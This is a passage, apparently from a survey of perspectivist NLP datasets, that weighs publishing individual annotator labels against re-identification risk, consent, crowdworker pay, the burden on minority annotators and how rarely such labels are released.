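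Stable identifiers are more informative when each person has provided many labels. *QuMAB* (2025) compares the number of labels per annotator in several datasets. The 2,571 annotators of CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, labeled about 200 each, while those of QUBIQ, a collection of medical images, labeled about eight. The paper also introduces STREET, a dataset of people's impressions of city scenes, with 4,300 labels per annotator. That is enough to study each person's habits closely, but publishing the labels also reveals much more about that person.

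### Recognizing a person from their labels

Removing names doesn't make annotators anonymous if someone can recognize their answers. Suppose that 123 people have all judged the same items and that any two of them agree on 70 percent. If an acquaintance knows ten of one person's answers, an average of about three other people will match all ten (122 × 0.7¹⁰ = 3.4). With twenty answers, the average falls to 0.1, so the pattern usually identifies one row. This calculation assumes that the items are independent. Few acquaintances know twenty such answers, but another dataset might contain them. If both datasets used the worker's platform ID, anyone could link the records without comparing answers.

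*A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset about which faces look alike, therefore replaced Mechanical Turk IDs with random ones. Dataset makers should draw new random identifiers for each dataset, although this prevents researchers from following the same person from one dataset to another.

Background details are a greater risk. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a unique combination of traits can identify an annotator much as an ID number does. If a model can identify people this way, a colleague who knows who took part can too.

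When a group of annotators is very small, a reader can learn a member's answers without knowing which row is theirs. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) assembles eight public datasets that have annotator identifiers, including the Brexit tweets. That dataset also records whether each of its six annotators is a Muslim immigrant, and only three are. All three labeled the tweet about a refugee as hate speech, so anyone who knows that a person was one of the three also knows how that person labeled it.

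*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that the risks of releasing individual labels are low in many practical cases, because annotators are usually professionals who have consented and their labels add no new health information about patients. It assumes random identifiers, only loose links to institutions and times, a release agreement that forbids misuse, and a data protection assessment. The argument is convincing for medical scans but doesn't fully apply to hate speech, where a label may reveal what the annotator thinks about religion, race or politics.

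Makers have several ways to lower the risk, and each gives something up:

- They can replace exact ages with broad bands and merge rare categories until nobody is unique, as the imaginary team in *CrowdWorkSheets* does. The smallest groups then disappear into "other", although their views are the ones that majority labels are most likely to lose.
- They can give the month instead of the exact time. Users then can't study fatigue or very fast answers unless the makers do it for them.
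- They can recruit more annotators. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) shows that one model can learn from 5,002 individual annotators, so a large crowd is no obstacle to this kind of research. It adds that better privacy also depends on merging the predictions for individuals effectively, which it didn't study.
- They can keep the test labels on a server that scores other people's predictions. Researchers never see the rows, but they also can't invent a new score or check for mistakes.

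For most datasets, using random identifiers and coarse dates is enough to justify releasing the labels, and the annotators' background information can stay behind an access agreement. Basile's advice to "always" publish individual judgments may not hold for a panel of three or six people judging sensitive material, unless they know what the file will reveal and agree to it.

### Consent, pay and the burden on small groups

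Annotators who agree to label tweets for money have not thereby agreed to have every answer published. The three annotators for *MedFabric* (2026), a dataset of fabricated statements in medical text, each had a call explaining how their annotations would be used in a publication, and gave consent before any work began. They earned $50 an hour. Their identifying details were discarded once their biomedical training had been confirmed, and the records were released under the names annotator_a, annotator_b and annotator_c. This process would be much harder with three thousand annotators.

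Crowdworkers also have less freedom to refuse. Díaz and colleagues cite estimates that the median wage on Mechanical Turk is about $2 an hour, and a survey in which 94 percent of crowdworkers had done work that a client rejected or didn't pay for. Some platforms let the client keep rejected work, so a maker who publishes every judgment could publish answers that nobody paid for, including the rows marked as failing the checks. Paying for every judgment in the file is a fair minimum. The imaginary team pays $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets, or $25 an hour. At that rate, five judgments for each of 20,000 tweets would cost about $15,600 before fees.

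Letting annotators withdraw their data conflicts with keeping them anonymous. The imaginary team keeps no link between people and their responses, so it can't remove anyone's data, and it tells annotators this in advance. If the file has no identifiers either, users can compare groups but can't see whether two dissents came from the same person. A reasonable compromise is to keep a private key linking people to their responses for a few months, honor requests to withdraw, and then destroy the key. The key could leak in the meantime, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

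The burden is heaviest on small groups. Suppose a maker wants three judgments from members of a targeted minority on each of 10,000 hateful comments, and can find 20 willing people. Each would have to read 1,500 comments, which would take more than nine hours at the imaginary team's pace. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such requests may be an undue burden, especially if the resulting system serves the group no better. They suggest learning from fewer labels and giving communities control over their own data, as movements for Indigenous data sovereignty propose.

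The burden of reading abuse is also a reason to publish individual judgments. If only the majority label is published, the next team that wants the 20 people's views will have to ask them, or people like them, to read the abuse again.

### Categories that misdescribe people

According to Munir and colleagues, annotation projects often reduce identity to two genders or a few broad racial groups because these categories are easy to calculate with. An annotator who fits none of them must choose a wrong one or leave the question blank. Users may then assume that the category explains the person's labels, although demographic traits explain little of the variation between individuals.

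Questions closer to the task may work better. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts annotators' ratings from demographics and survey answers about their online preferences, without using an ID to link each person's ratings. The survey answers were very useful, and asking for them was less invasive than asking extensive demographic questions. But dataset makers rarely collect such information. Of the 135 hate speech datasets Wang and colleagues examined, seven mention annotators' experience with the subject, with social media or with online abuse.

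Replacing demographics entirely would be a mistake, though. Fleisig and colleagues note that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree, and without background information nobody can check whether a panel included them. A short list of broad, optional categories, space for self-description, and two or three questions about relevant experience would cover most needs. The makers would have to summarize the free-text answers before release, since an unusual self-description can identify someone.

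### Hostile annotators and careless users

Dataset makers who publish every judgment will publish some by people who hold others in contempt. The hypothetical team in *CrowdWorkSheets* doesn't want annotators who take part in hateful online communities, so it excludes anyone who fails to flag several tweets that the team considers plainly toxic. This exclusion is defensible for a dataset meant to help protect people from abuse, as long as the makers describe it.

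Withholding the individual labels would not remove prejudice from the data. If three of five annotators despise the group that a tweet insults, their judgment already decides the majority label, and nobody can see why. With individual labels, a user can find annotators who never flag insults against one group and decide whether to exclude them. The main danger is that someone will deliberately train a filter to imitate those annotators. To limit misuse, the imaginary team asks for each user's affiliation and purpose and reviews requests one by one. Somebody has to do this for as long as the data are in use, and they may be as likely to refuse a critic as someone who would misuse the data.

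Many users will also merge the labels as soon as they download them, as most perspectivist papers have done when scoring models. That reduces the practical benefit of release, but leaves those users no worse off than if the makers had merged the labels for them. More seriously, users may merge the labels differently. When six annotators split three to three, one researcher may drop the tweet and another may label it sexist, so their scores aren't comparable. The imaginary team publishes no merged label, which forces users to choose a rule themselves. It would be more practical to publish an official majority label and the rule that produced it, alongside the individual labels and a script that scores predictions against both.

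### How common release is

The most direct count covers only one field, argument quality. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets about what makes an argument good, a question on which people often disagree. They could obtain 84 of the datasets, but only 24 came with individual labels. Since 18 of the 103 had no manual annotation, at most 28 percent of the manually annotated datasets came with individual labels. For 45 datasets, the makers gave no information about the annotators. For three, they had excluded annotators whose labels were inconsistent with their colleagues', so even releasing all the remaining individual labels would leave out some dissenters.

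Dataset makers sometimes release missing material when asked. Annotation guidelines were available for only 32 datasets, but guidelines for 14 more became public after Romberg and colleagues wrote to the makers.

Reporting has improved over time, though unevenly. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) compares human annotation in language research in two periods:

| What the makers reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
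|---|---|---|
| How they recruited annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Items per annotator | 16.4% | 25.2% |

Dataset makers now more often report how many people took part, but less often how many judged each item, which users need to know to interpret a majority label. Makers said they used soft labels to handle disagreement in 0.4 percent of cases in the earlier period and 0.6 percent in the later one. These figures cover what papers report, not which files makers release, so some may also have published individual labels. Reporting is also incomplete in hate speech research, where *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found both an agreement score and the name of the measure for only 13 of 28 datasets.

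Information about annotators is scarce even where individual labels exist. Frenda and colleagues list 21 datasets with individual labels, of which 14 are open to everyone, but only seven include anything about the annotators' backgrounds. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report that this scarcity limited their study of polarization. Xu and Jurgens note that makers have released more datasets with individual labels since that list appeared, including images and more languages. Lowmanstone and colleagues consider the Awesome Human Label Variation repository the largest collection of these datasets.

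A few datasets are good models for others. Measuring Hate Speech is open and combines individual labels with several kinds of background information. The toxicity data behind *Jury Learning* include individual ratings and a survey of the annotators' beliefs and experiences of harassment. Researchers must request access, which suits such personal material. For *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, annotators read situations that each came with a number and a moral verdict, then replaced the number with the range for which they thought the verdict would hold. The published corpus includes every person's range and the annotators' demographics.
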